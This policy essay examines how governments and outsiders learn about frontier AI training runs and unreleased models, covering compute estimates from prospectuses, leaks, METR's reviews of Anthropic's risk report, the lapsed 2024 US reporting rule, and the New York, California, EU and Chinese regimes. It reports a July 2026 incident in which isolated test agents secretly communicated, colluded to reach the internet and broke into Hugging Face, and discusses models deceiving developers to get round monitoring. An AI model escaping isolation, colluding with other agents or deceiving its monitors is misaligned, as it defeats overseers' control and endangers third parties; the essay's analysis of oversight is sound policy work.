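Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their spending, whether or not any AI law applies to them. Denain and Wu consider these documents their best source so far on how AI companies spend money on compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed $141 million and $216 million of research compute over their most recent twelve-month periods. Denain and Wu then estimated what the companies' released models had cost to train:

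cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They concluded that final training runs took 22.6% of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

An outsider can also run the formula backwards to find the largest run a company could have afforded. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35% in the main training phase. At the midpoints of these ranges, MiniMax's $141 million budget for the year would buy about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a single run that used all of it would probably have stayed below the American threshold. At the lowest price and highest utilisation, the run would have only just passed it. An outsider can therefore come close to ruling out a reportable run by using a prospectus written for investors, without a registry.

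The method has limits. MiniMax had spent some of the money up to fifteen months before the prospectus appeared, and the prospectus did not list training runs. Denain and Wu could divide up the total because MiniMax had published most of its models, but where it had said little, the margin of error was large. They estimated that Hailuo 02, a video model, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. If a company spent billions and published no details of its models, its total spending would be consistent with almost any distribution of runs.

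Anthropic is such a company, and it has now made its finances public too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted in October that it had filed its S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a share offering. According to an Infobae report that month, Anthropic claims in the filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is valuable evidence of how heavily the company relies on its own models, but outsiders can't tell from it which models did the work or whether any of them were unreleased.

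### What companies announce, and what leaks

Developers also reveal unreleased models when it suits them. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mathematicians could judge from these how capable the model was at mathematics. But the proofs did not show how much compute was used to train it, so outsiders learned almost nothing about the training run.

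Companies choose which figures to publish about their models, and they can stop at any time. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures for perplexity, a metric for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's leaders had just suggested using perplexity as a measure for limits on AI progress. Kaplan argued in the same post that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

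Other information comes out by accident. In March 2026, a data leak revealed Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft blog post in which the company called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Officials without inside contacts learned of a model with serious security implications through this leak.

Employees are another source. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release, and that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. A government would want to know this, and it became public without any filing. But an official can't check an anonymous employee's comparison or use it to work out when the models were trained.

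Outsiders sometimes learn about models used only inside a company, as the Mythos leak and the Axios report show. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) therefore exaggerates in arguing that such models generate no outside signals and that information about them comes out only when the company chooses. But models on sale attract user reports, independent tests and scrutiny from competitors, while signals about internal models arrive irregularly. A regulator can't infer from a month without such signals that no company has built anything new.

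Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem for regulators. An agency may need to know an internal model's training compute or capabilities to show that the model falls under its authority, but it can't demand those facts until it has established that authority. Outside estimates can't solve this problem if nobody outside the developer knows the model exists.

### How far ahead are undisclosed models?

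*Under the Radar*, a 2026 report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models at the top AI companies were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The report gives no source or method, and it doesn't explain whether "two months" means the wait before release or a gap in ability, measured by the pace of recent progress. It is best to treat the number as an informed guess.

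Some lead is unavoidable. As the institute explains, companies need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheap enough to run for customers, and staff can use it in the meantime. The delay can be much longer than two months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. But the public knew about o3 during those four months. OpenAI kept it secret only before the announcement, and outsiders don't know for how long.

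In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Acharya and Delaney describe another OpenAI model, which had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The public knew of it by August 2025 but would have to wait months to use it. Acharya and Delaney expect such delays to grow, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its competitors can't use it. They also point out that a foreign government trying to reach the forefront of AI would want to steal a model before its release.

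Later evidence suggests the lead varies a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of 15 July, covers an internal model known only as "Model 2". Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its best released model, but weaker in some areas. Four months later, the employees Axios quoted described a very large gap. The lead may have widened between July and November, which the America First Policy Institute had thought likely because companies now give new models to selected partners before the public. Or worried employees may judge the gap by different standards from those used in an official report. Nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right, and a figure for early 2026 is too old to settle the question.

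A lead measured in months also leaves out differences between versions of the same model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. Staff may also keep retraining an internal model and split it into several variants, with no release dates to separate one version from the next. Even an honest developer might then struggle to decide what belongs in a single registry entry.

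A government can restrict public models and miss unreleased ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with reduced abilities in sensitive areas. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the order named only the two existing models, so foreign employees could have used the better successor. Officials may have known about the successor and chosen narrow wording anyway. If they didn't know, advance notice of the training run would have helped them, but a registry entry due at release would have come too late.

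The institute wants companies to disclose such models to the government, and it is also concerned about developers that have never released anything. In both cases, outsiders can't establish whether a model exists, which is a more basic gap than an imprecise compute figure.

### What an assessor learned from non-public material

In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* with access to material missing from the public version. Its review can show whether hidden information changes an expert's judgement or merely adds detail.

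The first review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 20 October and examined the danger that the company's models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Examples missing from the public version did not change that conclusion, but led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

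METR had much wider access for its next two publications, both dated 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

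The public can't check that judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. The reviewers still had some doubts after seeing the redacted evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

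Anthropic shared this material voluntarily with METR, a private organisation, rather than filing it with a registry, and kept the right to redact what METR published. For the October review it could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A legal duty to share such material would give the government access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and officials could read confidential evidence without publishing it. But METR changed its view of the monitoring because of concrete examples in a long internal report. A form limited to the developer's name, the training compute and the date of the run would not have included those examples.

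## Did the US government need a reporting rule to know who was training large models?

The United States tried compulsory reporting from January 2024 to January 2025. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from two groups. Companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to report on the models' training. The term covers general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

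Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies about their capacity to support national defence. According to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), governments had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

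The Bureau sent companies a new mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On the same day Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, told an audience at Stanford University that companies would have to inform the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, which covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the answers.

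### The quarterly rule

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the single survey with regular reports. Any American citizen, permanent resident or company, and anyone else located in the United States, would have to notify the Bureau of either of these activities:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

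Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and the Bureau planned a separate survey for them.

The proposal did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold. The usual equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s assumes 16-bit numbers, and on 8-bit numbers about 50,000 would be enough. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 30% of its peak, would complete a reportable training run in:

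10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

Companies would email their notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any reportable activities planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions, another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to reply if the Bureau wanted something clarified. In any later quarter without reportable activities, the company would have to confirm this. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop sending them until it had something new to report.

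Officials could learn of a run well in advance, since a notice due on 15 April had to include plans up to 15 October. But a company that decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have to notify anyone until 15 July. On the cluster in the example above, it could finish the run in June, and officials might not receive its detailed answers until the second half of August.

The Bureau could ask about almost anything relevant to safety or national security, and Bullock notes that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for not complying. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or report when a model gained a particular capability.

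In October 2024 Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), he told agencies to revise or rescind the policies that stemmed from it. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published either a final rule or a formal withdrawal. The AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but that entry is based on a copy from November 2024. A later president could still order a similar survey, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

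### What officials knew before they asked

The survey itself is good evidence that the government did not need a reporting rule to know who was training large models. The Bureau sent it to companies that officials had already identified as developing or planning such models, so the government had a list of names before any company responded. Eight days after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) also named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose their activities.

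The proposed rule would not have made the list much longer. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for training runs and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", citing a count of large models that Epoch AI had published for free in April 2024. The Bureau was relying on this count more than seven months after sending out a compulsory survey.

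This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The Bureau would therefore have had to cite a public source even if it had better figures. Secrecy may also explain the odd estimate of "between zero and 15". Alternatively, the Bureau may not have known, since its notice lists the number of companies with relevant plans or hardware among the things the government needed to find out.

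The Epoch AI count also supports the case for a reporting rule. If virtually no model in use had crossed the threshold, then almost any reportable run either had not happened yet or had produced a model that outsiders couldn't use. The public record could tell them very little about such runs.

A survey also reaches only the companies on its mailing list, whereas the proposed rule would have obliged any American developer above the threshold to report, including those that officials had overlooked. This difference probably mattered little in 2024, because few organisations had enough computing power to be covered.

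Officials have had no obvious trouble finding the leading companies since the order ended. The Commerce Secretary did not need a federal register of developers to send Anthropic the letter restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The questions beyond names

Most of the information that the government wanted under the order and the proposed rule was not about identity. Some of it was public in 2024, some of it outsiders could estimate, and the rest only the companies had. ("Weights" are the parameters that a model learns in training.)

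| Subject | What outsiders could learn in 2024 | What a truthful filing could add |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Occasional announcements and leaks | Whether a run was planned, when, and how large |
| Computing clusters | Location and rough capacity of some large sites | Sites that outsiders had missed, exact capacity |
| Ownership and possession of weights | Usually the owner | Who else held a copy |
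| Physical and cyber security | General descriptions of company policy | The measures actually in place |
| Results of safety tests | Results that companies chose to publish | Unpublished results, including those for unreleased models |

Companies' training plans are the clearest case of private information. In January 2024 OpenAI was saying little about its work on a successor to GPT-4, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review article suggested that the government might be the first to know when work on GPT-5 really began. OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how much compute they had used even for GPT-4 and Gemini, which were already on sale.

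The value of asking about clusters has changed most since 2024. Outside researchers could then list only a small fraction of the world's AI machines, so a mandatory report on clusters would have revealed a great deal. Public coverage has since improved, especially for the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Stargate Abilene now exceeds the 2024 cluster threshold. The same report would add less today, at least for sites as conspicuous as Abilene.

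Test results were more private but also less uniform. The Bureau wanted the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials would have learned what each company's own tests had found, so a model could have seemed safer because its company had tested it less carefully than competitors tested theirs.

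The officials responsible for the rule mostly justified it as a way to answer these other questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes three officials, who talked about keeping pace with new developments, understanding the capabilities and security of advanced systems, and spotting new capabilities as they emerged. None said that the government needed help finding out who the developers were.

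### What the survey revealed

Companies answered the survey, but the government does not seem to have published any account of their answers, which ought to show whether officials learned anything new from it. The fullest official statement is the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary. It lists what companies had reported to the Commerce Department: the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this almost word for word.

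Neither statement contains a company's name, a number or a finding. The Bureau's press release of September 2024 calls the survey a "pilot" and gives no results either. The Bureau normally keeps such information confidential. At a hearing in July 2024, Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who later signed the proposed rule, described the Bureau's surveys under the Act as "highly confidential and bespoke", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls* (2026).

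We can conclude that companies gave the government some of their training plans, which outsiders mostly did not have. We can't tell whether the plans surprised anyone or led officials to do anything differently. The lack of published findings doesn't prove that the survey was useless, because the law would have kept any useful findings secret, but we also can't claim that it uncovered a hidden training run. The Bureau later proposed quarterly reports, but this is weak evidence that officials found the first answers valuable, since the order had already told the department to collect information on an ongoing basis.

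The statements about test results also leave unclear which models the results covered. In September 2024 the Bureau thought almost no model in use had crossed the threshold, yet by October companies had reported the results of red-team tests. They may have sent results for smaller models that were already public, or for larger ones still in development. Results for the larger models would have been much more useful to the government.

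No prominent critic of the rule seems to have argued that the reports would reveal nothing. Their objections were narrower. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a model can be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to the thresholds. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, objected to the government's use of the Defense Production Act to gather the information. McKernon and colleagues doubted that quarterly reports would capture anything more about safety, but they proposed a registry of their own. According to Bullock, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the rule without opposing compulsory reporting itself. None of these objections implies that the government already knew the companies' training plans.

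### Will officials always know the names?

In 2024 an official could name nearly every company that the rule might cover. Whether that remains true depends partly on how many organisations cross the thresholds as compute becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts how many released models will exceed each level of training compute.

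They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

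| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning's forecast closely matched early estimates. They cite estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Their median forecast rises during 2025 from 23 to 45 for the lower threshold and from zero to seven for the higher one, which at a steady pace gives about 29 and two by mid-April. However, this tests only the first few months of a four-year forecast. The intervals also contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence because Kumar and Manning had fitted their model to data from those years. The later figures are harder to check because several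 of the largest developers no longer publish the information needed for an accurate count.

The number of models can grow without the number of unfamiliar companies growing. If 15 companies released all 81 models in the median forecast for 2028, each would release between five and six on average. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, and the median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028. Most of the growth above a fixed threshold therefore comes from models much smaller than the largest ones, and less famous developers are likely to appear among these.

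Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do. Their model allows at most two developers at that scale if the largest run uses half of the year's training compute, and at most 20 if it uses 5%. An official could still easily list 20 companies. The sceptic's point about names could therefore hold for the very largest models through 2028, but become less reliable for a threshold that stays at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

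The forecast excludes unreleased models, so it can't show how many runs a register would cover. Its assumption that 40% of compute goes to released models may be too high for some companies. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's share at less than 10%, even when counting only its research compute.

Everyone in the field knows that Safe Superintelligence exists, but outsiders have no model from which to estimate what it has trained. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company, and it had never released a model when the America First Policy Institute wrote about it in mid-2026. The institute states that the US government therefore has no visibility into the company. That may be too strong, because officials could have private contacts there and the institute cites no evidence that they don't.

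Under the 2024 rule, Safe Superintelligence would have had to notify the Bureau if it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, whether or not it meant to release anything. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. A company with no plans to share a model could stay outside this arrangement, though the order also mentions models under development and doesn't make clear what access the government would have to them.

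The institute now suggests that leading companies report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores and how much compute they use to run them. These reports would be more detailed than the first notice under the rule that lapsed with Biden's order and, if monthly, would come three times as often. When the June order appeared, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, criticised the administration's reversal on federal scrutiny of new AI systems, CyberScoop reported.

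The government is least likely to know the names of foreign developers that rent American computers. The 2024 rule would not have applied to a foreign company working from abroad, even if it trained its model in Texas. The cloud company would have had to report a large cluster, but would not routinely have had to report who was renting it. In January 2024 Raimondo said that the Commerce Department would soon require cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The department drafted a separate rule for this because officials could list the leading American developers but had no comparable list of foreign customers.

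## What do the registration and reporting laws of 2026 collect?

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, several American states wrote reporting laws. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026. Unlike California's otherwise similar law, it includes a register of AI developers. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to file.

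Only a "large frontier developer" has to register. As the law firm Davis Polk explains, this means a company that had revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year and has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training.

### New York's register

The list of what a developer must file is short. Under Section 1428, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give:

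- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York State
- its larger owners
- a first, second and third contact person

Nearly all of this is already public. The companies publish their names and addresses on their websites, and the day after the portal opened, Chip Dispatch could name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that would have to register. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact persons. The contacts give the state no information about AI, but they may be the most practical item on the form, because they have to answer questions from the state and other government bodies, and an official dealing with an emergency needs a name and a phone number.

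Ownership is the exception, at least for private companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. Private companies tend to announce their big investors but often keep the exact stakes to themselves, so a government worried about foreign influence over a developer could learn something from these filings. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more. Google, for example, will presumably list Alphabet, which is already known to own it. The state loses little information under this looser rule, since American securities law already makes anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed company disclose the stake.

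The statement contains nothing about any model or training run, but the list of filers shows which companies accept that they have a model above 10²⁶ operations or are about to develop one. This is useful when a developer is so secretive that outside estimates of its compute could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. However, the entry won't show which model it was, when the company trained it or how far it exceeded the threshold, and a cautious company might register without being sure that it had to.

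The register also won't show when a developer starts a new training run. A developer renews its statement every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes, and a new training run changes neither. At 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision, the Stargate Abilene campus alone could complete about 380 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in the two years between filings.

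The revenue test leaves out the kind of company outsiders know least about. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model by mid-2026, so it probably did not have $500 million in revenue, however much it had trained. Two New York legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced a bill in late October that would close this gap. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, with or without a product on sale. These companies would report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would report any significant rise in a model's risk within 72 hours. A register that collected this information would differ greatly from the one that opened in November.

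### New York's confidential reports

The RAISE Act's other provisions are much more informative. Section 1422, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with weapons, committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, or escaping its developer's control.

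These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only authorised staff may read them. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous model that its developer has not announced. Outsiders now hear about such models mostly through leaks.

How much governments learn will depend on the developer. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not prescribe the tests, so a company that assesses little will have little to summarise. It also does not ask for the model's name or training compute. Summaries tend to leave out concrete examples, like those that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

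The quarterly schedule is also slow compared with the industry. If a company starts using a model internally in early January and releases it two months later, roughly the lead that the America First Policy Institute estimated for early 2026, the public will have the model before the state has a summary due at the end of March. The reports are most useful for models that stay internal for longer. The employees' accounts of November 2026 suggest that there are now more of these models, or at least more powerful ones.

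Incident reports are due sooner. Any developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are also confidential. From 2028 the state will publish a yearly report that aggregates the incidents and keeps the companies anonymous.

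The definition of an incident is narrower than the name suggests. Davis Polk lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test of deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

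So if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, this provision would not require the developer to tell New York unless someone was hurt. This gap is strange because theft before release is one of the main reasons to worry about undisclosed models.

The best-known incident of 2026 might not have qualified either. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents in July with the usual safeguards off. The agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, were supposed to stay isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, so the loss of control alone would not have counted.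 OpenAI might have had to report the agents' behaviour as deception, but its lawyers would have had grounds to disagree.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, says safety experts later found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May, well before the break-in, and let the training continue. OpenAI published its official report on 26 August, more than a month after the incident, so a 72-hour report in July would have reached officials several weeks earlier. The May observation would have been even more valuable, but New York would have received it only if OpenAI had included it in a risk assessment and then in the summary.

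All of this information goes to New York's state government, which may share reports with other government bodies but doesn't have to. Narayan proposes that it share them with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Until the state shares its confidential reports with the federal government, federal officials gain nothing from them. The office that will read the reports is new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

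### What developers must publish themselves

The RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites. Under Section 1421 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if one is. It must cover internal use and the protection of unreleased weights.

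When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The report does not have to include training compute, parameter count or training data, so a company that scored zero for openness about compute in 2025 could comply fully without raising its score.

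A developer can meet the requirement with a system card, the document that AI companies commonly publish alongside a new model. For a company that already writes thorough system cards, the law mostly requires what it already does. The requirement is still useful because companies have become less open, and a legal duty prevents them from ceasing to publish altogether. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that bears on security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't need to publish a transparency report for a model they never release outside the company.

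### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares it with New York's amended RAISE Act. The two laws use the same thresholds for compute and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers also have to send California regular summaries of risk from internal use.

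California's law differs from New York's in only a few ways. Developers in California report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and have 15 days to do so, compared with 72 hours in New York. Unlike New York's law, California's protects employees who report dangers, which could bring out facts that a developer left out of its reports. California has no register of developers' names and addresses, yet for most of 2026 it has had a legal right to the same kind of confidential information that New York is about to receive. A register may make New York's law easier to administer, but the state could get the useful reports without it.

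Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027, imposes duties similar to those in the other two laws and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch. Huxiu reports that the audits are annual and that the law explicitly regulates development as well as release. However, the main disclosures in these state laws are still due when the developer releases a model. Huxiu's commentary describes risk assessments of internal use and yearly audits as an indirect way to supervise what happens before release. An auditor with access to internal documents could find things that a company would never put in a summary, much as METR did at Anthropic, but a yearly audit is a slow way to learn about a model that might take weeks to train.

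### The European notification

The European Union's notification is the only one of these legal duties that directly concerns a training run. The two-week deadline and the estimate of compute come from Article 52 of the AI Act. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer may argue with its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model on its own initiative if it discovers an unreported one above the threshold.

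The Commission takes its argument for notice before training starts from a passage of the Act's preamble that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces. If the Commission enforces this reading, it will learn of large training runs earlier than any American government is entitled to.

The copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes from "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. The duty to notify falls on a "provider", and a company becomes one by placing a model on the market. A developer that plans to sell its next model in Europe can hardly avoid giving notice this way, since the recital plainly provides for notice in advance. But a developer that trains a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the Act doesn't apply. OpenAI's agents in July were mostly copies of a research model of this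 kind. Huxiu treats the Act's coverage of such models as an open question and the gap as a flaw in the law's design, because the legislators had finished products in mind.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not comment on the related question of which model versions were available in the EU. The published list would add less than the notices behind it, because outsiders had already counted about 30 public models above the threshold by April 2025. The main thing they lack is a reliable compute figure for each of the secretive companies' models, and the law doesn't require the Commission to publish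 those figures.

The Commission can also ask developers for information. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must document certain information for the authorities and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations.

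The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to Huxiu, they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers, and reportedly focused on systemic risk after the summer's incidents. Such a request can cover far more than the single figure in a notification. But officials have to know what to ask about, and a notice of an unfamiliar training run is one way to find out.

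### China's filings

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same test of public influence as its older register of algorithms. A company whose service meets the test must both file and carry out a security assessment. The rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover an internal model, however much compute went into it.

The Chinese authorities publish lists of the services that have filed, so foreigners can see who is offering what. The security assessments are private and may give officials a lot of information about how a service handles political content. The filings are a weak record of who is training large models because, like any list of products, they include a model only once it is ready for customers. There is also no reporting threshold based on compute.

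### The federal measures of 2026

The US government has not replaced the 2024 rule with another compulsory report on training. It relies on voluntary review of new models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that coverage will depend on a classified set of tests of a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The order gave agencies until 1 August to define a "covered frontier model".

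Officials could learn more from access to a model than from any form, since they can test it themselves rather than read the developer's summary of its own tests. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may also face more probing questions about architecture, training data and safety tests. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. A government that relies on voluntary participation learns most about the companies most willing to cooperate. Earlier agreements had the same problem. They gave a federal standards agency access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but not every frontier developer had signed one.

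The administration became stricter about incidents in October. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that a White House task force now requires AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but did not mention any penalties or means of enforcement in its statement, so it is hard to say whether a company that stayed silent would be breaking a law.

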